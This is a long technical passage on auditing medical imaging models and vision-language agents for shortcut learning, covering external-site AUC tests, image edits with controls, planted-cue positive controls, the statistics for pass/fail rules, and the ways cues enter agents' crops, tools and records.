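An *external-site test* measures a model's performance on images from a hospital that supplied no training data. It uses real, unaltered images and needs no access to the model's internals. But it can expose a shortcut only if the cue the model relies on is less strongly linked to the disease at the new hospital.

Suppose a model detects chest drains and nothing else. It gives every film with a drain the same high score and every other film the same low score. Let *a* be the share of pneumothorax films that show a drain and *b* the share of other films that show one. If ties count as half, the AUC is

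AUC = *a*(1 − *b*) + ½[*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)] = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2

The table applies this formula to some invented hospitals.

| Invented hospital | *a* | *b* | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 80% | 5% | 0.875 |
| New hospital with the same treatment habits | 80% | 5% | 0.875 |
| New hospital that X-rays most patients before treating them | 20% | 5% | 0.575 |
| Emergency department where nobody has a drain yet | 0% | 0% | 0.500 |
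| New hospital where most drains follow heart surgery | 5% | 20% | 0.425 |

This model would pass the test at the new hospital with the same treatment habits.

### Three hospital systems

In 2018, Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested whether networks trained on X-rays also work at other hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana.

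They trained networks on films from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana films only for testing. The table gives each network's AUC on patients who were not in its training data.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

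The AUC of the network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai films fell from 0.931 on the pooled test films to 0.815 in Indiana. That was still the highest AUC of the three networks in Indiana, so pooling the training data did not obviously make the network worse there. The 0.931 is odd because the same network scored only 0.733 on the NIH films and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films. Pooling the test films added comparisons between patients at different hospitals, which were much easier.

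### How well the hospital alone ranks patients

The formula for the drain also works if the cue is "this film comes from Mount Sinai". Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 films with pneumonia in the two collections (91.5%) and 27,881 of the 138,648 films without it (20.1%). Ranking patients by hospital alone therefore gives

AUC = ½ + (0.915 − 0.201)/2 = 0.857

Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for the same ranking on their test set, which contained about a fifth of the patients in a slightly different mix.

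These counts also help explain the 0.931. If every film with pneumonia is paired with every film without it, both films come from the same hospital in about a quarter of the pairs. To reach 0.931 overall, the network must have ranked about 98% of the remaining pairs correctly. Ranking by hospital alone would also get about 98% of them right, because nearly all of them pair a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who does not.

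Some of this success may be legitimate, because Mount Sinai's patients may have been sicker. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned that the hospital predicts pneumonia, yet by the same calculation it ranked about 89% of these pairs correctly.

A network trained to identify each film's hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the corner marker would not have hidden the hospital.

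Training at a single hospital does not avoid the problem either. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency department films without error. The two departments used different manufacturers' machines, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% versus 32.8%). The researchers noticed the differences between the machines' images only when they looked through the films afterwards.

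### Changing only where the pneumonia cases come from

To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, but the percentage at each hospital varied between sets. The values in the column for ranking by hospital alone come from applying the formula above to these percentages.

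| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Ranking by hospital alone | Network's AUC, same two hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The AUC at the two training hospitals rose when pneumonia was more common at one than the other, regardless of which had more, but it did not rise at Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used differences between the hospitals, though it does not show which part of the image they relied on.

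The evidence that imbalance made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker. Only 39 Indiana films showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the lowest AUC (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced set (0.645 to 0.819).

Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, report a more extreme failure. They trained networks on COVIDx, which combines five source collections but takes all its healthy films from one of them, and tested the networks on films from Chinese hospitals. One network, which classified films as COVID-19, other pneumonia or healthy, had an average accuracy of 34%, compared with 33% for guessing. Penalising features that revealed the source collection raised the AUC on the Chinese films by up to 0.13.

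### Passing with a shortcut, failing without one

DeGrave and colleagues warn that an external test alone may miss shortcuts that work at both hospitals, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam. Doctors often order portable X-rays for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so a pneumonia model that responds to the look of a portable film could do well at almost any hospital.

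A model that relies on the right evidence can also do worse at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues describe two reasons why this could happen with their data:

- **Labels.** At Mount Sinai, a film counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two collections used stricter rules.
- **Patients.** Most Mount Sinai films were portable X-rays of inpatients, while all the Indiana films showed outpatients. Milder disease is harder to detect.

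Such differences can also make a model look better at the new hospital, for example if doctors there selected clear cases and labelled them by hand.

Even if the AUC does not drop, a threshold chosen at one hospital could flag far too many or too few patients at another. When Zech and colleagues compared predicted probabilities with actual pneumonia rates, the slope ranged from 0.047 to 10.4, where 1 is ideal.

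Commercial products also tend to lose some accuracy at other hospitals. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of approved software that detects blood clots in the lungs. Sensitivity fell from 0.91 in internal tests to 0.89 in external ones, and specificity fell from 0.94 to 0.88. The share of patients without clots who got a false alarm therefore doubled, from 6% to 12%. These averages do not show whether shortcuts, different patients or different labels caused the drops.

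Riley warns in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many external studies are too small to give reliable answers. For example, Zech and colleagues found no significant drop in performance in Indiana for the network trained at NIH, but with only 39 positive films they could easily have missed a drop as large as the one at Mount Sinai.

### Making the test sharper

An auditor should calculate the AUC separately for each hospital, because a model can raise a pooled AUC by recognising the hospital. Matching patients with and without the disease on other suspected cues, as in the hip fracture study, removes the advantage of using those cues too.

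Splitting the results by a suspected cue can expose shortcuts that work at every hospital. The invented drain detector has an AUC of 0.875 at any hospital that uses drains in the same way, but only 0.5 when films with a drain and films without one are evaluated separately. The groups can be small, though. If 80% of pneumothoraces have a drain, a test set with 100 pneumothoraces contains only 20 without a drain.

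Bhave, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) combined several of these precautions in *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays*. They trained a network at Columbia University's hospital to detect a thickened or enlarged left ventricle, then tested it on films from Columbia and 8,003 films from Stanford. The labels at both hospitals came from heart ultrasound measurements with the same cut-offs, so differences in radiologists' wording could not affect them. They also excluded portable films. The AUC was 0.80 at Columbia and similar at Stanford.

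Pacemakers and heart transplants could still have helped the network at both hospitals, so Bhave and colleagues trained and tested new versions without patients who had either. As with occlusion, a retrained network does not show what the original one uses, so an auditor should also test the original network on patients without a pacemaker or transplant.

Testing a model at several new hospitals makes it more likely that a shortcut will no longer be linked to the disease in at least one of them. The results can vary widely. *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models* (2026) tested a model on videos from hospitals that had supplied no training data, and scored how well the part of the video it selected overlapped with the correct part. Extra training intended to tie answers to the evidence raised the score from 33.9 to 72.5 on one collection, but only from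 33.3 to 38.9 on another.

The auditor should also check that the hospital is new to the model. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external tests in only 40 of 213 studies. Most of the 40 used another public collection. Sometimes this was a different edition of the training collection, which may contain scans from the same hospitals.

### Shortcut testing

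Some patient characteristics, such as age, are related to disease in much the same way at most hospitals, so a model's reliance on them may never show up as a drop in AUC. Brown and colleagues developed *shortcut testing* for such cases. It does not need a second hospital, but it does need many versions of the model:

1. The developer adds a second output that predicts the patient's age, then trains versions in which the internal features contain more or less information about age.
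2. A simple formula predicts age from each version's features. The smaller its error, the more information about age they contain.
3. The developer measures how much each version's sensitivity and false-alarm rate vary with patients' age.
4. If versions with more information about age also treat age groups less equally, the model is probably using age as a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues trained 125 versions of a network that detects pleural effusion on chest X-rays. In the original data, patients with an effusion were about three years older on average than those without one, and the correlation between age information and unequal performance was weak but significant (0.22). The correlation rose to 0.67 when the team removed X-rays to widen the age gap to 11 years, and it was not significant when they balanced the ages.

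Widening the gap also raised the average AUC from 0.882 to 0.901, so an auditor who looked only at the AUC would have preferred the more biased networks. Measuring the amount of age information in the features would not have revealed this bias either. Among networks with similar amounts, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on the biased data.

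The method shows whether a shortcut is present but not how large its effect is. It also requires records of the characteristic and a developer willing to retrain the model many times, so an outside auditor can rarely use it alone.

### Estimating the result without outside data

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate a model's AUC elsewhere using only its own hospital's data. They randomly shuffle the pixels within each image and train a new network on the results. Shuffling destroys all the anatomy and leaves only the mix of bright and dark pixels. If the network still beats guessing, they attribute its success to differences in how the hospital acquired the images, and subtract it:

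estimated outside AUC = inside AUC − AUC on shuffled images + 0.5

| Training data | Inside AUC | AUC on shuffled data | Estimated outside AUC | Actual outside AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR chest films | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 and 0.76 |
| CheXpert chest films | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 and 0.76 |
| COVID-19 chest films | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for lung scarring | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
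| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Across all the datasets, the inside AUC was too high by 0.20 on average, while the estimate was too low by 0.04. But the estimate was off by 0.18 on the ECGs, and for the CheXpert network the ordinary inside AUC was more accurate. Networks trained on shuffled data averaged only 0.52 on shuffled data from elsewhere, which supports the assumption that such cues rarely transfer.

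The method has a serious gap as an audit for shortcuts. Shuffling destroys the shape of a marker or drain along with the anatomy, so the estimate largely misses these shortcuts. It may also penalise legitimate evidence, such as the brighter area of lung that pneumonia causes.

An auditor who has only unlabelled images from the new hospital can at least compare models. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, divide these images into groups by the model's predicted probability of pneumonia. For each group, they train one simple classifier that treats the whole group as diseased and another that treats it as healthy, then test both on labelled images from the original hospital. If one classifier performs much better than the other, the group probably consists mostly of diseased patients or mostly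 of healthy ones, which means the model has separated the two well.

The new method ranked six models, each with a small classifier trained on top, for use on PadChest. With labelled films from any of three other collections, the ranking was right except for one pair of neighbouring models. Ranking by AUC on the labelled films was better with one collection, equal with another and worse with the third. The new method had a clearer advantage when only 50 labelled films were available.

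*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) instead corrects the model's confidence and uses it to estimate accuracy. Both approaches predict how well a model will perform without explaining why, so a model that relies on a shortcut shared by both hospitals could still get a good result.

### Vision-language models at a new hospital

It is hard to know which hospitals are new to a VLM. Larrea and colleagues chose PadChest because none of their six models had trained on it, whereas the other three public collections appeared in the medical models' training data. Developers of commercial VLMs rarely list their training images, so an auditor should use films that no hospital has published.

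Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, trained models on PadChest to match films with their reports, then tested them on OpenI, a collection from Indiana University. At best, a model ranked the correct report in its top ten for 0.22% of OpenI films, compared with 0.15% by chance. The best result on PadChest was 0.26%, compared with 0.07% by chance. The models were closer to chance on OpenI, but they did so poorly on PadChest that the test shows little about the effect of changing hospitals. Several reports can also share the same text, so some choices counted as wrong may have been right.

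The same study reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.88 for image networks trained on NIH films and tested on CheXpert. It gives no matching AUC for NIH, so the size of any drop is unknown. A simple formula could also predict, from the models' features, which folder an OpenI film came from. Bouaziz and colleagues note that the folders may not correspond to hospitals.

Good external tests are uncommon for models that combine several kinds of data. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026) reviewed studies that compared such models with models using one kind of data. Only 28.4% of an older group of studies, and an estimated 20.9% of a newer group, tested both models at another site or in a different population or setting.

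### What cleared devices report

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved 1,357 AI devices by December 5, 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Estimates of how many were tested at several sites depend on what counts as evidence.

In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to read 1,227 of the FDA's public summaries. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50% between 1995 and 2025. On this point, GPT-4.1's classifications matched people's 86% of the time in one sample and 90% in another.

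Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, found evidence of testing across several patient groups, institutions, devices or outside datasets in 174 of 519 summaries from 2021 to 2025 (33.5%). They had already excluded 586 summaries with no relevant evidence on this or related topics, and including those would lower the share to about 16%. The yearly share peaked at 45.5% in 2024 and then fell sharply.

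Study details are even scarcer. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found information on study sites for only 127 of 691 devices cleared up to 2023, and the median for those 127 was four sites. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found reports of a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices, but about half of those reports did not include the study's design.

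Testing at several sites may not be external testing, because the same hospitals may have supplied the training data. An auditor should ask the manufacturer which hospitals supplied training images and request separate results for each test hospital that did not supply any.

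## Combining the tests into one audit

An audit has to run several tests, because each leaves open an explanation that another can rule out. Suppose a hospital wants to use a VLM in its emergency department. The model receives a chest film and the question "Is there a pneumothorax?", and the clinicians mainly suspect that it relies on the presence of a chest drain to answer. *Generalization of Artificial Intelligence Models in Medical Imaging* (2022) gives some support for this suspicion. It describes a pneumothorax network that raised false alarms and whose heat maps highlighted the tips of catheters in the chest.

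### The order of work

| Step | With only an interface to the model | With weights and training data as well | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | Clinicians draw the region, list the suspects and set the pass marks | Also count how often each suspect accompanies the finding in the training films | Nobody has seen a result that could sway these choices |
| 2. Ordinary films | Measure sensitivity and specificity, and ask each question several times | The same | A model that always gives one answer cannot reveal a cue |
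| 3. Swaps | Run the text-only control, then swap in other patients' films | The same | A model that ignores the film would seem free of every visual cue |
| 4. Occlusion | Cover the region, then everything else | Also use saliency maps and concept rankings to add suspects | It is cheap and can point to a cue that nobody listed |
| 5. Edits | Add and remove each suspect, with control edits | The same | Edits take the most work, so the auditor should know where to aim them |
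| 6. Unedited films | Compare films with and without each suspect, and test at new hospitals | Also retrain the model without the suspect | The model will meet unedited films in use |
| 7. Internals | Not possible | Patch activations for cues that the edits showed to be decisive | Patching needs a known effect to trace |

Skipping a step can reverse the audit's result. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports two VLMs that never answered "yes" on 432 films with a pneumothorax. An auditor who began by adding drains to healthy films might see no change in the answers and pass both models, although neither can detect the disease.

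Wang and colleagues rank evidence in a similar order. The weakest is a cue that software has flagged. The evidence is stronger if the model can still answer when part of the input is missing, and stronger again if removing only the cue changes the answer. Experts then confirm that the edit left the medical content intact. *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026) applies the same logic to agents. It finds which tool's output predicts the label, deletes the predictive part, and compares the effect with that of a control deletion.

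Not having a model's weights may hinder an auditor less than expected. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra audit models that predict stroke outcomes from 25 clinical facts. For two neural networks, it wrote formulas that explained 94.7% of the variation in the output when it could only query the network, and 95.1% when it also had the weights. Those models used tabular data, so the result may not carry over to images. Not having the training data is probably a greater obstacle, because an auditor who had it could see a link between drains and pneumothorax before running any test.

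Some suspected cues, such as age, are hard to edit in an image. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) describes one test for auditors who can access a model's internal features and another for those who have only its scores. In the first, the auditor removes the information about age and sex from the features, retrains a simple classifier and measures how far the AUC falls. The auditor then repeats this on pairs of diseased and healthy patients of similar age and the same sex. If the AUC no longer falls, the classifier was using age and sex because they predicted the diagnosis in the unmatched data. In the second test, the auditor checks whether the model's scores rise with age among healthy patients, and how far the AUC falls on the matched pairs.

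### Planting a cue to test the audit

If an audit finds no reliance on a cue, either the model doesn't rely on it or the tests are too weak to detect that it does. To find out which, the auditor needs a *positive control*, a copy of the model that is known to rely on the cue.

An auditor who has the model's weights can train such a copy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses training data in which every pneumothorax case has a drain, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses data in which 75% of those cases do. The auditor should confirm that the copy has learned the cue, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their planted tags.

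An auditor who can reach the model only through an interface can plant the cue outside the model. Liu and Yang did this with a program that altered the model's output before the auditor received it. For the drain, the program would pass on the VLM's answer when a separate detector found no drain, and answer "present" on a chosen share of the films where it found one. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) found every drain in its test set, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%. This set-up also checks the edits, because a detector trained on real drains should also detect those added by editing.

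The auditor also needs a *negative control*, a model known not to rely on the cue. One option is a program that looks up each original film's correct label, so any effect the audit finds in it must come from a scoring mistake. This program cannot show how a real network reacts to editing, so the auditor should also test a copy of the model trained on films where drains are equally common with and without pneumothorax.

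Liu and Yang's results show why both controls matter. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and the only flaw it missed was the smallest of its kind. But it also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw, though some of those reports described real but small irregularities. The prompt had named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the study does not show how well the auditor would find an unexpected one. Likewise, finding a planted drain shows that the audit can detect drains, but not that it could detect blur.

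By planting the cue at several strengths, the auditor can find the weakest reliance that the tests detect. Sharma planted signals this way and found that the matching test could not detect AUC losses below 0.005, so it can't rule out smaller losses. In the drain example, the auditor might train three copies of the model on datasets in which 60%, 75% and 90% of pneumothorax films show a drain. If the edits reveal reliance only in the 75% and 90% copies, a model that passes the edit test could still rely on drains as much as the 60% copy does.

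### Rules before results

The auditor should decide what counts as a failure before running the model. In the example, the clinicians set a margin of 5 percentage points for the drain's effect beyond that of the control edit. The model fails if the whole 95% interval lies above 5 points and passes if the whole interval lies below. If the interval includes 5, the result is inconclusive. Sharma's rule, which repeats the test on 20 random sets of pairs, also treats the result as inconclusive if between 11 and 17 of them show a loss.

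The plan should also specify the measure. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which activation patching seems to identify the parts of a model that detect heart attacks. The finding does not hold, because incidental shifts in the output had raised the probability, which was the chosen measure.

A rule can be stricter than intended. Gurram and colleagues wanted 95% confidence that no more than 10% of erasures had failed, which meant specialists had to accept all 36. A single reader who sometimes sees lesions in lesion-free images, as theirs did, would almost never accept 36 in a row. Their plan reduces this risk by requiring two radiologists to agree. Trying the rules on the planted and clean copies first would show whether a sound model can pass.

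The number of films determines what a pass can mean. If an edit changes no answers in *n* independent cases, the highest true rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 films, this upper limit is just under 1%, so up to about 100 answers among 10,000 patients could still depend on the cue. The calculation assumes that the edits worked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of drug trials that report no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

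Asking a VLM about the same film five times makes the answer for that film more reliable but does not add a patient, so 300 answers can represent fewer than 300 cases. In Liu and Yang's study, the three runs on each model always agreed about the planted flaw, so the 72 runs counted as only 24 independent results.

Testing many suspected cues makes false alarms likely. With 20 harmless, independent cues, each tested at the usual 5% level, the chance of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving 0.25% for each of the 20. Gurram and colleagues did this for 27 comparisons. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, so it suits a first screening. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) applied it to 36 comparisons between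 institutions.

These corrections make false accusations against the manufacturer less likely, but they also make it easier to miss a harmful cue. A claim that a model relies on none of the 20 cues needs its own correction. Replacing 0.05 with 0.0025 (0.05/20) in the formula raises the limit for 300 unchanged answers from 1% to 2%. Getting back to 1% takes about 600 films per cue.

### Adding and removing the drain

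The auditor selects 200 films, each from a different patient, that show no drain and no pneumothorax and that the VLM correctly labels "absent". An editing program makes two versions of each film. One has a drain pasted in. The other, the control, has a strip of the same shape from another drain-free film pasted in the same place. The auditor asks the VLM about each version five times and uses the majority answer.

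| | Control edit: "present" | Control edit: "absent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drain added: "present"** | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| **Drain added: "absent"** | 4 | 150 | 154 |
| **Total** | 6 | 194 | 200 |

The drain changed 46 answers (23%) and the control edit changed 6 (3%), a difference of 20 points. Only the 48 films on which the two edits gave different answers contribute to this difference:

difference = (44 − 4)/200 = 0.20

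standard error = √[44 + 4 − (44 − 4)²/200] / 200 = 0.032

95% interval = 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.032, or about 14 to 26 points

The whole interval is above the 5-point margin, so the model fails. Correcting for 20 suspects would widen the interval to about 10 to 30 points, and the model would still fail. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved confidence intervals for the difference between binomial proportions*, warns that this simple interval can be unreliable and gives better ones, which matter most when few films have discordant results.

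The *McNemar test* calculates how often chance alone would produce such a lopsided split. If the drain had no more effect than the control edit, the 48 films should divide about evenly, and a split of 44 to 4 would occur less than once in 100 million audits. For smaller samples, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the "mid-*p*" version because the traditional exact version too often misses real differences.

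The auditor then removes the drain from 150 films that show both a drain and a pneumothorax, all of which the model calls "present". Removing the drain changes 12 answers to "absent" and a control edit changes 9, including 4 films that change under both edits. The difference is 2 percentage points, with an interval from about −3 to 7. The interval includes the 5-point margin, so the result is inconclusive. If the rates stayed the same, about 370 films would bring the upper limit below 5 points.

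The second result matters more in an emergency department, where most patients with a pneumothorax have no drain yet, and the first matters more on a ward. If real drains affect the model the way pasted ones do, about one in five patients whose lung has healed would get a false alarm while the drain is still in place. The auditor should report both results and check them on unedited films of untreated and healed patients.

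### When the tests disagree

Averaging the tests into one score would hide such differences. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published scores for methods meant to stop models from using shortcuts. The best method on one test was the second worst on another, partly because the tests measured different things. Disagreement between tests can also help an auditor work out what the model is doing.

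| Conflicting results | Likely reading | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Good AUC at other hospitals, large effect from adding a drain | Drains accompany pneumothorax at those hospitals too | Calculate the AUC separately for films with and without drains |
| Covering the drain changes many answers, removing it by editing changes few | The model reacts to the cover, the cover also hides part of the lung, or the edit left some of the drain | Compare with an equal-sized cover elsewhere, and have a radiologist check the edits |
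| Adding a drain changes many answers, removing one changes few | Either the drain or the pneumothorax is enough for a "yes" | Remove both from the same films |
| Swapping films changes many answers, covering the region changes few | The model uses something outside the region, or the outline is too tight | Enlarge the cover in steps |
| Poor AUC at other hospitals, no effect from any suspect | The patients or labels differ, or nobody listed the cue | Match the patients and relabel a sample, then erase the finding where possible |
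| Large loss from removing age information, none in patients matched for age | Age helped because it predicted the disease in that data | Check that there are enough pairs to detect a loss |
| Good results on edited films, poor ones on unedited pairs | The developer may have trained the model on similar edits | Give more weight to the unedited pairs |
| Large effect from an edit, low recovery from patching | The patch missed the tokens or layers that carry the cue | Keep the verdict from the edit |

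Sharma's study includes an example of the age conflict. Removing age and sex information lowered the AUC for glaucoma by up to 0.09 on one set of eye photographs, but the loss was no longer detectable after matching for age. Matching left only 79 pairs, so a small loss could have gone undetected.

An edit with a good control usually deserves more weight than a heat map or an external AUC, because it changes the suspected cue and little else. This no longer holds if specialists can see that the edit failed, or if the same edit also changes the clean copy's answers.

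### What the report should state

Another team needs enough detail to run the same audit and to see which choices came after the results. For the drain example, the report should include:

- the model's exact version, the dates of access, all settings, the image size and the full wording of the prompt
- the intended use, the outlined regions, the list of suspects and the 5-point margin, with the date on which the clinicians fixed them
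- a list of the films, how the auditor chose them, and how many patients they came from
- the editing program, the edited films themselves, and how many edits the specialists rejected
- the counts in each cell of the table (2, 44, 4 and 150), because the two percentages alone do not give the interval
- the number of repeated questions, and how the auditor counted refusals and split answers
- the results for the planted and clean copies, including the weakest planted cue that the audit found
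- every suspect tested, including those with no effect, and the correction used

The report should also label each analysis by how fully the auditor planned it in advance. Gurram and colleagues call an analysis *pre-specified* if they fixed its data, comparison and decision rule before seeing the data, *descriptive* if they planned it without a decision rule, and *post hoc* otherwise. They kept the dated plan in their own public repository, but a third-party registry would be stronger evidence that nobody changed it later.

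The conclusion should name the cues and effect sizes that the audit could rule out. Wang and colleagues call their repaired test set "shortcut-mitigated" instead of "shortcut-free" because other cues may remain.

Commercial models change and are eventually withdrawn, so the auditor should save every answer before scoring any, as Liu and Yang did. Another team can then recheck the scoring even if it can no longer query the model.

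## What a certificate for a vision-language agent could rest on

An agent that receives a chest film might zoom in on one corner, run a program that outlines the lungs, read the file's header and open last week's report before it answers. A chest drain could influence every step. The agent may crop to the drain, the outlining program may trace it as the edge of a lung, and the report may mention it. If the auditor erases the drain from the film but not from the report, the answer may stay the same even though the agent relies on drains. The audit therefore has to cover the whole sequence of steps.

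### Where a cue can enter

At each step the agent chooses an action based on everything it has received so far, and the result is added to its input for the next step. A cue can affect the answer directly or by changing what the agent examines next. *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026) describes an agent that zoomed in on a marker in the corner to identify the type of image. That is a sensible use of a marker, but an agent that has learned to look for markers could also use them to guess the hospital.

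Tools add their own errors. According to *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), an agent may choose the wrong tool, accept a flawed outline or open the wrong series of images. Text that comes with an image can also give away the answer. In their study of medical test questions, Wang and colleagues list captions, scanner overlays, file names and screenshots among the ways this can happen.

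| Step | How an outside cue can enter | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a crop | The agent zooms in on a marker or a drain | Replace the crop with one from elsewhere in the film | Shift the original crop slightly |
| Calling a tool | The tool returns a wrong measurement | Return a known error | Return the correct result in the same format |
| Reading the header | A field reveals the ward or the scanner | Change that field | Change a field that should not matter |
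| Reading earlier reports | A sentence mentions a drain | Delete the sentence | Delete an irrelevant sentence of the same length |

The auditor can keep all the earlier steps fixed and change the result of one, which shows how much that result matters and helps to locate a problem. Changing the film or the record at the start and rerunning the agent also captures any change in what the agent does next. A certificate needs this second test, because patients receive the answer from a complete run.

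For the drain, the auditor should test all four combinations of film and report, since each occurs in hospitals. A new patient has a drain in neither, a drain inserted an hour ago appears only on the film, one removed yesterday appears only in the report, and a patient under treatment has it in both. If a drain in either source is enough for the agent to answer "yes", removing it from one source at a time in the last case will not change the answer, and the auditor will not detect that the agent relies on either.

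### Crops the agent does not need

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use the crops they request. They gave six models detailed everyday photographs and replaced every requested crop with one of the same shape from a random part of the photograph. On one set of questions, DeepEyes scored 83.3% with its own crops and 83.8% with random ones, while Thyme fell from 83.2% to 82.2%. A log of DeepEyes zooming in on the right object would therefore give a false impression of how it reached its answer.

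Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, but its crops may not account for all of the drop. The model often detected that the crop was wrong and requested another, and 84.8% of its runs reached the limit on tool calls. When the researchers forced models to answer at the limit, accuracy recovered only partly.

They also replaced one crop at a time, keeping all earlier steps fixed, and measured the probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one. For DeepEyes, this gap grew by 0.412 on average after a real crop and by 0.359 after a random one, so about 87% of the gain came without the requested view. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap grew by 0.200 after a real crop and by 0.001 after a random one. The same test on chest films would show whether an agent needs its crop of the lung.

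### Tools that help and mislead

In *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (Zhang, Catalano and colleagues, 2026), three programs outlined the optic disc and cup on 400 eye photographs and calculated the cup-to-disc ratio, which doctors use to look for glaucoma. When a VLM received all three results, 178 answers that had been correct without them became wrong. Balanced accuracy fell only from 0.636 to 0.627 because other answers improved.

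The VLM's accuracy was 83% when all three ratios were roughly correct, 61% when one was wrong and below 50% when more than one was. But on chest X-rays, tool results raised balanced accuracy for pneumonia from 0.676 to 0.821. An auditor has to find out how the agent responds when a tool's output is wrong, and can't treat tool output in general as an outside cue.

Zhang and colleagues then had a second copy of the VLM compare each tool's result with the image and decide which results the first copy would receive. Balanced accuracy for glaucoma rose to 0.730. Passing on the same number of results at random gave 0.637, so the improvement came from choosing the results, not just from reducing their number. The second copy still let through about one in five of the wrong outlines.

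### Records and headers

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave models chest films with clinical text and asked whether each film was normal. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time. Replacing the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis lowered its accuracy to 18%, while replacing the film in the same way left it at 82%. A model that did not use the film and scored 83% from the text would score about 17% with the opposite text, so GPT-5 behaved almost as if it had no film. It did have some ability to read films, though, since it scored 67% with the film alone.

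Following the text was reasonable in this test, because GPT-5 scored 83% from the text alone. The team's second experiment is easier to interpret. It added as many as five reports that were irrelevant to the question, such as one on a knee X-ray. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, while LLaVA 1.5's fell from 79% to 66% and that of MedGemma 1.5, a medical model, fell from 85% to 71%.

Patient details can also help. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), adding them raised one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores by 7.3 percentage points but lowered the same score for Gemini 3 Flash Preview by 3.9 points.

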